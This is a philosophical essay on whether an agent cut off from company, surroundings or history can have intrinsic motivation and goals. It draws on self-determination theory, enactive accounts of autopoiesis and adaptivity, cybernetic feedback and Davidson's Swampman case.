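# Can an isolated agent have intrinsic motivation? Enactive and relational accounts of goals, will and understanding

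## What do "intrinsic motivation" and "isolated" mean here?

Psychologists use the term "intrinsic motivation" for what moves people and animals to do an activity for its own sake, such as play, exploration and many hobbies. Roboticists and philosophers have since adopted the term and changed its meaning. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether an agent could have such motivation entirely by itself. Some think goals, will and understanding exist only in an agent's dealings with its surroundings or with other agents, while others think a solitary mind could have all of these.

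A sailor stranded alone on an island spends some weeks finding food and water, then starts carving driftwood into birds that nobody will ever see or buy. His case doesn't settle whether an isolated agent can have intrinsic motivation, even though he looks like one that does. An uncle taught him to use a knife, he grew up among people who liked carved things, and he has wood, a beach and two hands. Someone who doubts that an isolated agent can have intrinsic motivation can accept all of this, because by "isolated" she may mean that the agent never had company, has no world to act on, or has no past. She may also mean something by "intrinsic" that has little to do with enjoying a hobby.

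### Three senses of intrinsic motivation

Loosely, an agent is intrinsically motivated when what moves it to act does not come from an outside reward or a goal assigned by someone else. Psychologists, engineers and enactive philosophers each define the term more precisely, in different ways.

Psychologists usually define intrinsic motivation as Ryan and Deci (2000) do in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, as doing an activity for its inherent satisfactions rather than for a separable consequence. Experimenters first noticed it in animals, which explored and played even without food or other reinforcement. This was difficult to explain with the behavioural theories of the time, which traced all behaviour to rewards or to bodily drives such as hunger. The castaway is intrinsically motivated if he carves because he likes carving, but not if he carves a fish hook in order to eat, since the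 fish is a separable consequence.

A motive can be extrinsic even when nobody else is around. Suppose the castaway carves because he would feel ashamed to be idle. Ryan and Deci call this introjection, which means that a person has taken in a demand from others and now enforces it on himself through guilt or pride. They class this motive as extrinsic. Someone who does a dull job because he has come to accept its purpose as his own also has an extrinsic motive, in their view, though a much more autonomous one. In this debate, "will" means the capacity to take some of one's motives as one's own and to act on them. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, warn roboticists against confusing internal with intrinsic motives, using the example of a child's homework. A child who works to escape punishment responds to something outside him. A child who works because he wants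 a certain job one day has an internal motive, but he still works for an end separate from the homework. Only the child who enjoys the maths problem for itself has an intrinsic motive.

The standard laboratory measure even depends on the participant being alone. Experimenters give people a task, with or without a reward, then announce that the task is over and leave each person alone in the room with it and a few distractions. The more time someone spends on the task when neither pay nor approval can follow, the more intrinsic motivation the experimenters infer. The participant is only briefly away from other people, though. Ryan and Deci add that intrinsic motivation exists within a person in one sense, and between a person and an activity in another, because nobody finds everything interesting. So the psychological sense already involves a relation, but it can be a relation to an object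 rather than to another person.

Engineers wanted a form of intrinsic motivation they could program. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical signal called reward, which a designer usually ties to a task, such as winning a game. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own learning or control. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), a good intrinsic reward should be independent of any task, and the agent should be able to compute it from its own sensors and world model, without outside feedback on how well it is doing. It should also work for many bodies without retuning, while still reflecting the agent's particular body. Curiosity is one such signal when a programmer defines it as progress in predicting what comes next.

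Even engineers draw the line between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation in different places. Oudeyer and Kaplan borrow from the 1960s psychologist Daniel Berlyne the idea that interest depends on comparing pieces of information, as in novelty or surprise, whatever the information is about. On this definition, a robot that looks for surprising situations of any kind has an intrinsic motivation. An animal that looks for food to keep its metabolism in balance does not, because its interest is specifically in food. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the agent's state and action, and an intrinsic reward as one that changes as the agent's own way of behaving changes. It places both kinds inside the agent, which is another reason not to read "intrinsic" as "internal".

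The remaining sense comes from the enactive approach, the view that minds arise from the activity by which living beings maintain themselves and engage with their surroundings. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). In their view, an organism enacts, or brings forth, a world that has meaning for it by moving around in that world and dealing with it. They opposed the idea that the senses deliver data, the brain builds an inner model of a ready-made world, and commands for action follow. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) traces the approach back to the philosophers Husserl, Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, and notes that the approaches now grouped under the label differ in important respects. The strand that matters for motivation is about value. It holds that some events are good for a living thing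 and others bad, whatever an observer thinks, because a living thing falls apart unless it keeps itself going.

Motivation is intrinsic in the enactive sense when its norms, the standards by which an act can succeed or fail, come from the agent itself. Di Paolo (2005) argued in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* that this requires a system not only to produce itself but also to regulate itself with respect to the conditions under which it survives. Rafiee and Sutton ask two questions: whether a system evaluates its own behaviour, and whether the standards for that evaluation are its own. A program that learns from labelled examples does not meet either condition. A reinforcement learner evaluates how its behaviour turned out over time, but it uses a reward function that somebody else wrote. Rafiee and Sutton grant that curiosity-like rewards reduce the designer's control, but conclude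 that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized". Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke made a similar complaint in 2009. According to Guckelsberger and Salge's *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, they argued that a designer cannot make anything matter from the system's own perspective by supplying values from outside.

A motive can be intrinsic in one of these senses but not in another. A hungry animal's search for food is close to a model case of the enactive sense, because the animal's own survival sets the standard. Yet Oudeyer and Kaplan give the same motive as a typical non-intrinsic one, and for Ryan and Deci it is also extrinsic. The surprise-seeking robot is intrinsically motivated in the engineer's sense but not in the enactivist's. The psychological definition would also require that it get satisfaction from surprises, and whether it does is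 a further question. Psychologists would readily say that the castaway who carves so happily that he forgets to fish is intrinsically motivated, but his case is harder for an enactivist to explain because the carving works against his survival.

### Self-determination theory and the need for other people

Ryan and Deci's definition is part of self-determination theory, a larger account of human motivation. The theory bears on isolation because one of its three basic needs is a need for other people. It defines a need as an innate psychological requirement for growth and health. *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) compares such a need to a plant's need for water, because one identifies either by observing what flourishes when the need is met and withers when it isn't.

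- **Autonomy** is the need to act with a sense of volition, in line with one's integrated sense of self. It does not mean independence from others.
- **Competence** is the need to be effective in dealing with one's surroundings.
- **Relatedness** is the need for close ties with other people, in which affection and care go both ways.

People seldom act in order to meet these needs. Deci and Ryan describe a man who sits down at a keyboard in the evening and loses himself in the music. He plays because the music interests him, but he would stop enjoying it if someone forced him to play or if the piece were too hard for him. His enjoyment therefore depends on autonomy and competence, even though he doesn't play in order to get them.

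A good deal of experimental evidence links autonomy and competence to intrinsic motivation. Paying people for an interesting task tends to make them less willing to do it later for free, and threats, deadlines and surveillance have similar effects. Praise for good work increases intrinsic motivation, as long as people feel responsible for the result. Deci and Ryan cite a meta-analysis of 128 studies that they conducted with Richard Koestner, which found that every kind of tangible reward that depended on the task undermined intrinsic motivation. Robert Eisenberger and Judy Cameron had earlier concluded from their own meta-analysis that the effect was largely a myth. Deci and Ryan call that work fatally flawed, but they are not neutral judges, since it contradicts their own findings.

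The case for relatedness is weaker, as Deci and Ryan more or less acknowledge. One study found by accident that children showed very little intrinsic motivation when they worked on an interesting activity beside an adult who ignored their attempts to interact. This is poor evidence about isolation, because the children were not alone, and being snubbed may well be worse than being alone. Other studies link infants' exploration to secure attachment to a parent, and pupils' intrinsic motivation to teachers they experience as warm. But Deci and Ryan point out that people often play solitaire or hike by themselves, and they conclude that intrinsic motivation does not require company at the time. They describe a secure base of relationships as a "distal support", a background condition that makes intrinsic motivation more likely and more robust.

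They do make one much stronger claim, that nobody develops in an optimal, healthy way if any of the three needs is neglected. But this claim is about growing up well and staying well. It doesn't rule out that a person who had never had company might still have some intrinsic motivation, though stunted or fragile.

### Kinds of isolation

An agent is socially isolated if it has no contact with other agents. It is environmentally isolated if it neither senses nor acts on anything outside itself. It is historically isolated if no evolution, upbringing or training shaped its present organisation.

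The timing of the isolation also matters. The castaway is alone now, but he brought a language, a craft and a lifetime of other people's opinions to the island. We can therefore infer little from his carving about a creature that had been alone from birth. If Deci and Ryan are right about distant support, that creature might lack what sustains the castaway's motivation.

| Case | Social isolation | Environmental isolation | Historical isolation |
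|---|---|---|---|
| Hermit | Now, but not while growing up | No | No |
| Animal that hatches alone | From the start | No | No: evolution shaped it, even if no parent did |
| Brain kept alive in a vat | Since its removal from the body | Yes, unless a machine supplies its inputs and responds to its outputs | No |
| Newly assembled duplicate of a person | It has never met anyone, but may have company at once | No | Yes |
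| Program running alone | While it runs | Depends on its inputs and outputs | No: people designed or trained it |

None of these is isolated in every way. Only something like a brain that forms by chance in empty space would be. An argument about one row may therefore not apply to another.

A brain in a vat still takes in oxygen and nutrients from its surroundings, but it lacks perception and action. If a computer feeds it a simulated world and responds to its commands, as in the familiar philosophical version, then it does sense and act on something outside itself, though not on what it thinks it is dealing with. Moreno-Bote and colleagues remark in passing that an isolated brain in a dish "arguably holds little relevance" to understanding cognition. In their own theory, though, animals act to keep open the widest variety of future paths of action and state, and those paths can run through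 neural activity such as planning and thinking. That idea does not obviously exclude a brain that cannot sense or act on anything outside itself. Oudeyer and Kaplan likewise allow imaginary stimuli to be intrinsically motivating.

Historical isolation is easy to overlook because no animal has it. Salge and colleagues use biology's distinction between ultimate and proximate causes. The ultimate cause of an animal's curiosity is evolution, which favoured curious ancestors, and the proximate cause of its poking around in a hole today is the curiosity itself. A duplicate of the animal assembled a moment ago would share the proximate mechanism but lack the ultimate cause. Whether it would also share the animal's goals depends on whether having a goal is a matter of how an agent works now or of how it came to exist.

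### Causal and constitutive dependence

The claim that motivation "depends on" other people or on an environment can mean that they help cause it or that they are part of what it is. A tennis player's skill depends causally on her coach, who helped produce it, but she would have the same skill if she had learned the same strokes alone. A match depends constitutively on an opponent, because an opponent is part of what a match is. Without one, she is only practising her serve. Something's past can also be constitutive. A forged banknote that matches a real one down to the last fibre is still a forgery, because part of what makes a note genuine is where it came from.

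Deci and Ryan's claim about relatedness is causal. They even say that good social conditions catalyse rather than cause intrinsic motivation, which they regard as an inborn tendency. Enactive claims about the environment are often constitutive. On this view, perceiving is a way of engaging with the world, so removing all engagement also removes perception. Sometimes a constitutive link comes from a definition. Empowerment, which engineers have proposed as an intrinsic reward, measures how far an agent's actions could affect what it later senses. Guckelsberger and Salge note that it falls to zero when the agent has no influence over the world it perceives. An agent in complete environmental isolation therefore has no empowerment, but this follows from the choice of measure and leaves open whether the agent could want anything.

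The distinction also limits what we can learn from observation. If an animal loses interest in everything after months alone, company may have been either a cause of its motivation or a part of it. An animal that had never met another and still explored for the sake of exploring would be more informative. It would count against the view that contact with others is part of such motivation, though company might still usually help to produce it. A defender of the constitutive view could reply that the animal has no real goals, but she would need a reason that did not simply repeat her definition of a goal.

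## How can a living system have goals of its own?

The castaway's knife is for cutting only because people make and use knives to cut things. Enactivists think that living things have purposes nobody gave them. Their argument goes back to Immanuel Kant, who compared an organism with a watch in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). One wheel of a watch turns another, but no wheel makes another wheel, and a broken watch doesn't mend itself. A tree's leaves feed the branches that grew them. In section 65 Kant wrote that every part of an organism exists through the other parts and for their sake, and that the parts produce one another. An organism is therefore "both cause and effect of itself", as Weber and Varela (2002) translate him in *Life after Kant*. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose. He rejected the idea that things in nature exist for the use of something else, for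 example that rivers exist so that people can sail on them.

Kant thought that human minds cannot fully explain an organism in mechanical terms, and so have to judge it as if someone had designed it. In his view, we cannot find out whether it really has purposes. Weber and Varela went further, drawing on the work of Hans Jonas, a twentieth-century philosopher who wrote about metabolism.

A stone persists by keeping the same matter, whereas an organism persists only by replacing its matter. It takes in food, builds some of it into its body and gets rid of waste, and it dies if this exchange stops for good. Jonas concluded that an organism has a freedom that a stone lacks, because it does not depend on any particular bit of matter, and also a need, because it cannot do without a fresh supply. He called this combination "needful freedom", a phrase that *Horizons for the Enactive Mind* (Di Paolo,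 Rohde and De Jaegher, 2007) also uses.

### Closure and precariousness

Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana described a similar circle in the early 1970s, in terms of chemistry. A cell's metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism needs. They called this kind of self-production autopoiesis. In 1979 Varela generalised the idea beyond chemistry and called the result organisational closure. A system has it, by the definition that De Jaegher and Froese (2009) quote in *On the Role of Social Interaction in Individual Agency*, if it meets two conditions:

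1. Its processes form a network in which they depend on one another, in a circle, to arise and to keep going.
2. Together they make up a unity that one can recognise in the domain where the processes take place.

A cell meets the first condition because its metabolism and its membrane sustain each other, and the second because the membrane sets the cell apart from the surrounding chemistry.

A closed organisation still exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, although the word "closure" suggests isolation. A plant needs sunlight for photosynthesis, as Huffermann (2025) points out in *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*, but the Sun would go on shining without the plant. Sunlight therefore supports the network but is not part of it, because a process belongs only if it also depends on the rest of the network.

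However, a process can be circular without having goals. In the water cycle, for example, evaporation leads to rain and rain to more evaporation. Theorists of biological autonomy argue that the Sun and the shape of the land largely determine how the water circulates, and the cycle produces neither. A cell, by contrast, produces the enzymes and the membrane that channel its chemistry. Di Paolo and colleagues also require the network to be precarious, meaning that it breaks down unless it keeps acting to sustain itself. An arch doesn't meet this requirement, because its stones hold one another up without having to do anything.

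Weber and Varela infer purpose from this organisation. If a cell's activity produces the cell, and the cell would otherwise fall apart, then the activity has a purpose, the cell's continuation, which nobody outside had to assign. The surroundings acquire meaning in relation to that purpose. Sucrose, for example, becomes food only when a bacterium swims toward it and lives off it. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for this evaluation of the surroundings by what they mean for the agent's continuation.

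### A bacterium running out of energy

Di Paolo saw a gap in this argument. Self-production is all or nothing. A cell meets the norm as long as it produces itself, and when it stops there is soon no cell left. The norm therefore separates living from dying, but it doesn't explain how one situation can be better or worse than another for a cell that is still alive. Sense-making needs such differences, because the bacterium has to treat sugar as worth approaching before it starves.

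Imagine a much simplified bacterium that can store 10 units of energy, burns 1 unit a minute and dies if its store reaches zero. In a poor patch of water it absorbs 0.5 units a minute, so its store falls by 0.5 a minute. In a rich patch nearby it absorbs 1.5, so its store grows by 0.5 a minute. Three bacteria start in the poor patch with full stores, and after 12 minutes each has 4 units left. One, the drifter, does nothing. Another, the swimmer, detects that its store is low and falling, and swims to the rich patch. The swim takes two minutes and burns an extra 0.5 units a minute. The third also does nothing, but a current happens to sweep it straight into the rich patch.

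| Minute | Drifter | Swimmer | Lucky drifter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 (dead) | 5 | 8 |

By the standard of self-production alone, the drifter is doing as well at minute 19, with half a unit of energy left, as it was at the start. Only the swimmer regulates its approach to the boundary. The lucky drifter ends up with more energy but did nothing to bring that about. A larger store of energy wouldn't give a drifter this regulation either. If it started with 100 units in the poor patch, it would last 200 minutes but still do nothing about its decline.

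Di Paolo's term for what the swimmer has is adaptivity. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to its environment. His definition, which De Jaegher and Froese quote in full, has two parts that apply when the system is close enough to the limit of what it can survive:

1. The system distinguishes tendencies that lead toward the limit from tendencies that lead away from it, and acts on them accordingly.
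2. As a result, it moves the dangerous tendencies closer to the safe kind or turns them into it, so that it does not run into the limit.

The swimmer turns a loss of 0.5 units a minute into a gain of 0.5. If there were no rich patch, it could instead slow its metabolism from 1 unit a minute to 0.6. Its 4 units would then last 40 minutes rather than 8, but it would still run out eventually, because it would be losing 0.1 units a minute.

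At minute 14 the swimmer is worse off than the drifter, because swimming uses energy. Adaptive behaviour can bring an animal closer to death for a while. De Jaegher and Froese mention migrating species that go hungry for long periods because they breed far from their main source of food.

A spreadsheet could hold these numbers and a rule that moves the bacterium when its store falls to 4, but it would not be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, because nothing happens to a spreadsheet when one of its numbers reaches zero. A system must be precarious to have anything to lose, and it must also be adaptive for its closeness to that loss to make any difference to it. This addition is one reason Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive Approach*, find the popular label "autopoietic enactivism" potentially misleading. They write that the main developments since the original theory of autopoiesis have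 extended it and perhaps departed from it.

### Agents, habits and goals

Much of what happens to an adaptive system is not its own action. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) therefore set three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, which McGann (2014) takes up in *Situated Agency*.

- **Individuality:** the system's own activity marks it off from its surroundings.
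- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is itself a source of what goes on between it and its surroundings, and does not merely undergo it.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates this activity in relation to norms.

The lucky drifter's arrival at the rich patch fails the asymmetry condition, because the current carried it there. A muscle spasm starts inside a person, but it fails the normativity condition, because the person isn't regulating it by any standard. Barandiaran and colleagues combine the conditions by defining an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. They think that even very simple precursors of cells could qualify, and they do not restrict agency to living things.

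Much of what people do has little to do with metabolism, and enactivists explain much of it by extending the idea of a self-sustaining pattern to behaviour. A habit lasts only if someone keeps it up. A woman who runs every morning gets fitter and sleeps better, which makes it easier to run the next day, but if she stops for a few months the habit fades. Missing a morning is a lapse by the standard of the habit, even if it does her health no harm.

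De Jaegher and Froese count habits and lasting relationships within a group among the sources of norms beyond metabolism. Someone who is about to lose her job faces the breakdown of her identity as an employee, though her metabolism is unaffected. An extreme dieter sticks to one norm even though it harms his metabolism. Enactivists can use this idea to help explain the castaway who carves when he ought to be fishing. Carving has become a way of life for him, with its own standards for doing it well or badly.

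But smoking and nail-biting also sustain themselves, probably better than jogging does. If every self-sustaining pattern brings its own norm, a smoker's habit succeeds whenever she lights up, even when she is desperate to quit. The account can explain why several standards apply to her, but not which of them are hers in the sense that matters for the will, since she might reject even her strongest habit.

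A norm also falls short of a goal in the everyday sense. The runner's habit sets a standard for this morning, while her plan to finish a marathon next autumn sets an end many months away, which she can tell a friend about, track her progress toward, or give up. The bacterium is goal-directed, since it acts toward an end and corrects its behaviour when it strays, but it has no plans. Enactive theorists have explained biological maintenance much more fully than social and cultural goals like the marathon. Di Paolo and colleagues admit that thinking and imagining are among the approach's underdeveloped areas, although they don't accept that it can only ever explain simple skills.

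### Do motives make a difference to the body?

If a physiologist could explain every movement of a runner's legs by what her nerves and muscles were doing, the runner's wish to finish the race would seem to add nothing to the explanation. Froese (2023) argues in *Irruption Theory* that cognitive science lacks the concepts to describe how motivations, as such, help to produce behaviour. He credits the enactive approach with progress for putting norms at the core of life and mind, but a norm that makes no difference to what the body does would not motivate anything.

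Froese argues that a motive is not an additional physical cause. When a motive is involved, the body's physical state determines less of what happens next, and an observer sees this as variability that physiology cannot predict. Froese calls this an irruption. *Making Mind Matter with Irruption Theory* (2023) proposes a test, the "Participation Criterion", which says that a bodily process involving an end must in principle be distinguishable from one without an end by changes in its unexplainable variability. Irruption theory therefore predicts that a process's entropy rate, roughly how much new unpredictability it generates per unit of time, rises when an end is involved.

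According to the paper, this is consistent with evidence linking conscious intention to fluctuations in neural activity. That support is fairly weak, because effort or attention might make neural activity more variable for ordinary physiological reasons, and an undiscovered cause would look the same in the data as no cause.

It is also hard to see how unpredictability could produce the right behaviour. *On motivating irruptions* (2024) calls this the randomness challenge and argues that Froese has difficulty meeting it. If the physical state of the body leaves the outcome open, something still has to explain why the runner speeds up toward the finish instead of wandering off the course. Randomness can be useful to bacteria. *E. coli* alternates between swimming roughly straight and tumbling into a random new direction, and it reaches sugar by tumbling less often when the concentration is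 rising. Random tumbles alone would not steer it toward the sugar, and the regulation that does so has a chemical explanation. *On motivating irruptions* recommends explaining behaviour at several levels at once, with motivations at one of them, which would not require the physical explanation to be incomplete. The argument from closure and adaptivity doesn't need irruptions either, but without them or something like them it leaves open what a motive adds to the mechanism.

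### Is staying alive the same as wanting to?

Huffermann borrows a comparison from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A teaspoon of salt responds to water by dissolving, and a plant's roots respond to it by changing the direction they grow. Only the roots respond in a way that fits the role of water in keeping the plant alive. This difference supports the claim that a plant's response can succeed or fail, but it is less clear that it shows a plant wants water.

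Weber and Varela claim that even the simplest organism has a subjective perspective and an interest in its own existence. Part of their argument, taken from Jonas, is that we know striving from the inside because we are alive, and can therefore recognise it in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. Critics call this anthropomorphism. Our sense of what is striving is not very reliable, since a wind-up beetle that keeps bumping into a skirting board can look determined too. An enactivist would rightly answer that the beetle is not precarious in the relevant way, but that argument depends on how the bacterium is organised, and our feeling of kinship with it adds little.

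The bacterium's organisation shows that it will fall apart unless it acts. Concluding that it minds whether it falls apart requires a further premise connecting self-maintenance with having a point of view, and neither closure nor adaptivity supplies that premise. The enactivist can give up the claim that the bacterium minds and keep the claim that its standards of success are its own. Most of her argument about norms would still hold, but she would have shown less than the word "motivation" usually implies.

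The philosopher Barrett considers even "value" ambiguous here. The original enactive framework was purely proscriptive, meaning that its norms allowed whatever did not destroy the organism. Barrett finds it hard to tell whether Weber and Varela stay within those limits, and he thinks that later work on adaptivity did not settle the matter. The bacteria example shows why, since the swimmer acts only to avoid danger, when its store falls to 4. Nothing in its behaviour makes 8 units better than 5. One could add a rule that made it seek sugar at all times, but the definition of adaptivity does not require one.

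### Play, sacrifice and reproduction

Play seems to be a counterexample, because young animals spend energy on it and sometimes get hurt. The enactivist can reply that play builds skills, or that it has norms of its own, as the carving does. Di Paolo and colleagues speculate that play lets people learn to change the meaning of concrete situations and so develop a further level of self. These replies explain how play might fit into a life that sustains itself. But the psychologists asked why someone enjoys a game with no further end in view, and a theory of norms doesn't obviously answer that.

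Sacrifice is harder to explain as self-maintenance. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade preserves neither his metabolism nor, for more than a moment, his identity as a loyal comrade. The best reply comes from Jonas, who denied that survival for its own sake was the measure of life and asked what was supposed to last. On this reading, a person maintains a particular way of living, and the soldier might feel that he could not go on as himself if he let the others die. This makes sense of his choice, but it changes the theory, because his norm comes from what he cares about and not, like a bacterium's, from the fact that he would otherwise cease to exist.

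Pacific salmon stop eating when they swim upriver, spawn and then die, so the journey can't be explained by the individual's self-maintenance. Huffermann, following Maturana and Varela, argues that self-production comes before reproduction, because there has to be an individual before there can be anything to reproduce. That is true, but it doesn't follow that reproduction serves self-production. Evolution easily explains the journey, since the fish that made it left descendants, and some philosophers base purpose on that history instead of on what the organism is doing now. An enactivist who wants to keep to the present could treat the population as a larger self-sustaining system, but then the journey's purpose would belong to the population, and the goals of the individual fish would still be unexplained.

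### Does the observer supply the purpose?

Someone could accept everything about how a cell works and still deny that it has purposes. Huffermann distinguishes two responses to Kant among biologists and philosophers. Some treat purpose as a heuristic. They ask what a heart is for because this helps them find out how it works, and they no longer need talk of purpose once they know the mechanism. Others, including enactivists, want to show that purpose is part of nature. Classical autopoietic theory and the enactive approach disagree about this, though both hold that a cell produces itself. *Living systems*, which compares the two, notes that talk of purposes and values is usually out of place in describing nature, and asks whether living things are different enough to require it.

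The enactivist can point out that the circle of dependence exists whether or not anyone is watching. If the cell stops making membrane, it falls apart. She can add that purpose in her sense involves no mysterious force and no future event that pulls the present toward it. The sceptic should grant all this, but he can still doubt whether the continuation of the circle counts as a goal, since the circle's existence doesn't settle that question.

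Kant could not see how to explain an organism's purposiveness in terms of its parts. G. W. F. Hegel thought that one should instead use purposiveness to explain other things. In his example, a severed finger is no longer a finger, because it was one only as part of a living body. It follows that one should study how the whole organism senses and acts, and take it as given that the organism has ends. Much enactive research on cognition proceeds this way, though it cites Kant more often than Hegel.

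A Kantian can welcome that research without changing his mind, since he never denied that it is useful to think of organisms as having purposes. The enactivist might reply that we believe in things like electrons because theories that include them explain so much. That reply is reasonable, but it commits her to showing that purposes explain something that mechanisms do not. A sensor that detects low energy and a motor that responds to it would account for the swimming bacterium's whole journey. This account leaves out that the journey was a success, and the two sides disagree about whether its success is a further fact about the bacterium or a way of describing it.

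### Could such a system be alone?

Weber and Varela deny that there can be an individual "which is isolated and folded into itself". A living thing needs matter and energy from outside, so an organism without any exchange would soon have nothing left to maintain. This need is constitutive as well as causal, because an organism is a way of turning its surroundings into itself. But an organism could have this exchange and still be environmentally isolated, like a brain in a vat without a simulated world. A cell that got its sugar through a tube and merely slowed its metabolism when its store ran low would be regulating its own state. Barandiaran and colleagues would not call it an agent for that, since they require an agent to regulate its interactions with its environment too.

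None of this requires other living things. If the swimmer were alone in its pond, its store would still run down and sugar would still be food. De Jaegher and Froese argue that social interaction partly constitutes agents like us, but their argument relies on further premises about interaction. The definitions of closure and adaptivity don't mention the past either. A bacterium assembled molecule by molecule a minute ago would already have a boundary to stay away from.

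## Do goals depend on history or surroundings?

On the enactive account, a bacterium assembled by chance a minute ago has goals, because it will fall apart unless it acts. Other accounts of purpose don't require an agent to keep itself alive. Some philosophers and scientists explain a system's purpose by how it corrects its errors, others by what evolution selected it to do, and others by the surroundings that guide it. Still others ask only whether attributing goals to the system makes its behaviour predictable. The accounts therefore differ on which kinds of isolation would leave an agent without goals.

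### Purpose as the correction of errors

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between the current state and a goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) turned this idea into a definition and helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

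They started from voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses the goal, and the muscle contractions follow without being chosen. They argued that negative feedback guides the hand. Signals from the goal show how far off the hand is, and the hand moves to reduce that error. Some machines work in the same way. They called a torpedo that homes in on a ship "intrinsically purposeful", unlike a clock, which runs in an orderly way but isn't heading for any final state. By "intrinsically" they meant that reaching a goal is part of how the torpedo works, though the navy still chose the goal.

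Feedback can also make an error larger. Suppose a machine is 8 metres to the left of a light, and at each step it moves right by half its error. Its error falls to 4 metres, then 2, then 1. If it instead moves by two and a half times its error, it ends up 12 metres to the right, then 18 to the left, then 27 to the right. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this overshooting to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient's hand is steady at rest but swings more and more widely as he brings a glass of water to his mouth. This patient is an awkward case for them, though they don't say so, because he wants the water just as much while the feedback is failing.

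Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel later identified two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Persistence is returning to a path toward the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is finding such a path from many different starting points. A thrown ball lacks persistence because it doesn't correct its path when the wind blows it off course.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has both. It brings the room back to 20 if someone opens a window, and it reaches 20 whether the room starts at 12 or 17. Yet hardly anyone thinks a thermostat wants the room to be warm. The person who set the dial wants that, and if she turns it down to 10, the thermostat will let the room cool just as reliably.

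I think the cybernetician should accept that the thermostat is goal-directed but deny that this means it wants anything. She can add that feedback systems vary widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguish an amoeba, which only follows a source, from a cat, which runs toward where the mouse is going to be. Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, regards organisms as collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. In an animal, one system can also set the target for another, as when the body raises its own temperature during a fever. So nobody needs to set the target from outside, though the account doesn't explain why an animal has the targets it does.

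A goal that doesn't exist poses a further difficulty, because it can't send signals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem in 1959 with the example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. One plausible reply is that the cat compares what it senses with an internal specification of a mouse. But this significantly changes the 1943 account, which defined a goal as a relation to another object or event. If the standard of comparison can be inside the agent, then everything else feedback needs can be too, at least when the agent is regulating its own states.

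### Purpose as the result of selection

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explained the difference by defining a part's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. We have hearts today because their pumping helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, while the noise did not. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, report that most work in teleosemantics, which explains meaning by biological norms, still relies on functions of this kind. They prefer to base norms on self-maintenance.

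The historical account explains failure well. A heart too diseased to pump is still supposed to pump, because past hearts were selected for pumping. Failure is harder to explain by feedback alone, since a broken thermostat that no longer corrects the temperature would have no goal to fail at.

However, something can have a function without having a goal. A polar bear's white fur has the function of hiding the bear, but the fur isn't trying to hide it. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) set selected-effect theories aside as accounts of function rather than of goal-directedness. Millikan connected function to goals through desires. In her view, a desire has the function of helping to bring about what is desired, because our ancestors' desires did this often enough to be worth having.

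She could also explain desires that are new in evolution, such as the castaway's desire for a driftwood bird, which none of the castaway's ancestors gained anything by having. When a chameleon matches a background on which no chameleon has ever sat, the resulting pattern still has the function of hiding it, because selection favoured the mechanism for matching whatever background is there. Similarly, the castaway's desire could get its purpose from a general capacity to form desires.

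### Swampman

Donald Davidson described the best-known test case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Swampman is historically isolated, but he has a world to act on and people to interact with.

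Davidson denied that Swampman had thoughts, because Swampman had no personal past in which he could have learned words or met the people he seemed to recognise. On the selected-effects account, the lack of an evolutionary past is enough to rule out functions. Selection never favoured Swampman's heart for pumping, so pumping isn't its function, and his apparent desires have no functions either.

Suppose Swampman's throat is dry. He goes to the kitchen, finds that the tap doesn't work, and walks next door to ask for a glass of water. He does exactly what Davidson would have done, and the same things happen in his nerves and muscles. It seems absurd to deny that he was trying to get water.

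Millikan accepted this consequence. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she had already imagined a chance duplicate of a person and concluded that it would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes, though it might well be conscious. She defended this conclusion as part of a theory of what purposes are, not an analysis of how people use the word. Similarly, a different liquid that looked and tasted like water would not refute the discovery that water is H2O. She later added that we can generalise from one human being to another because we have a common origin, whereas Swampman resembles us only by accident.

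Her comparison with chemistry is a good answer to anyone who appeals only to ordinary usage. The argument about generalising is weaker, because a doctor who knew that Swampman was an exact duplicate could predict aspirin's effect on him as well as its effect on Davidson. An evolutionary past explains why there are creatures that look for water, but it doesn't help explain how Swampman got to his neighbour's door. If we talk about goals to explain what an agent does next, Swampman has them.

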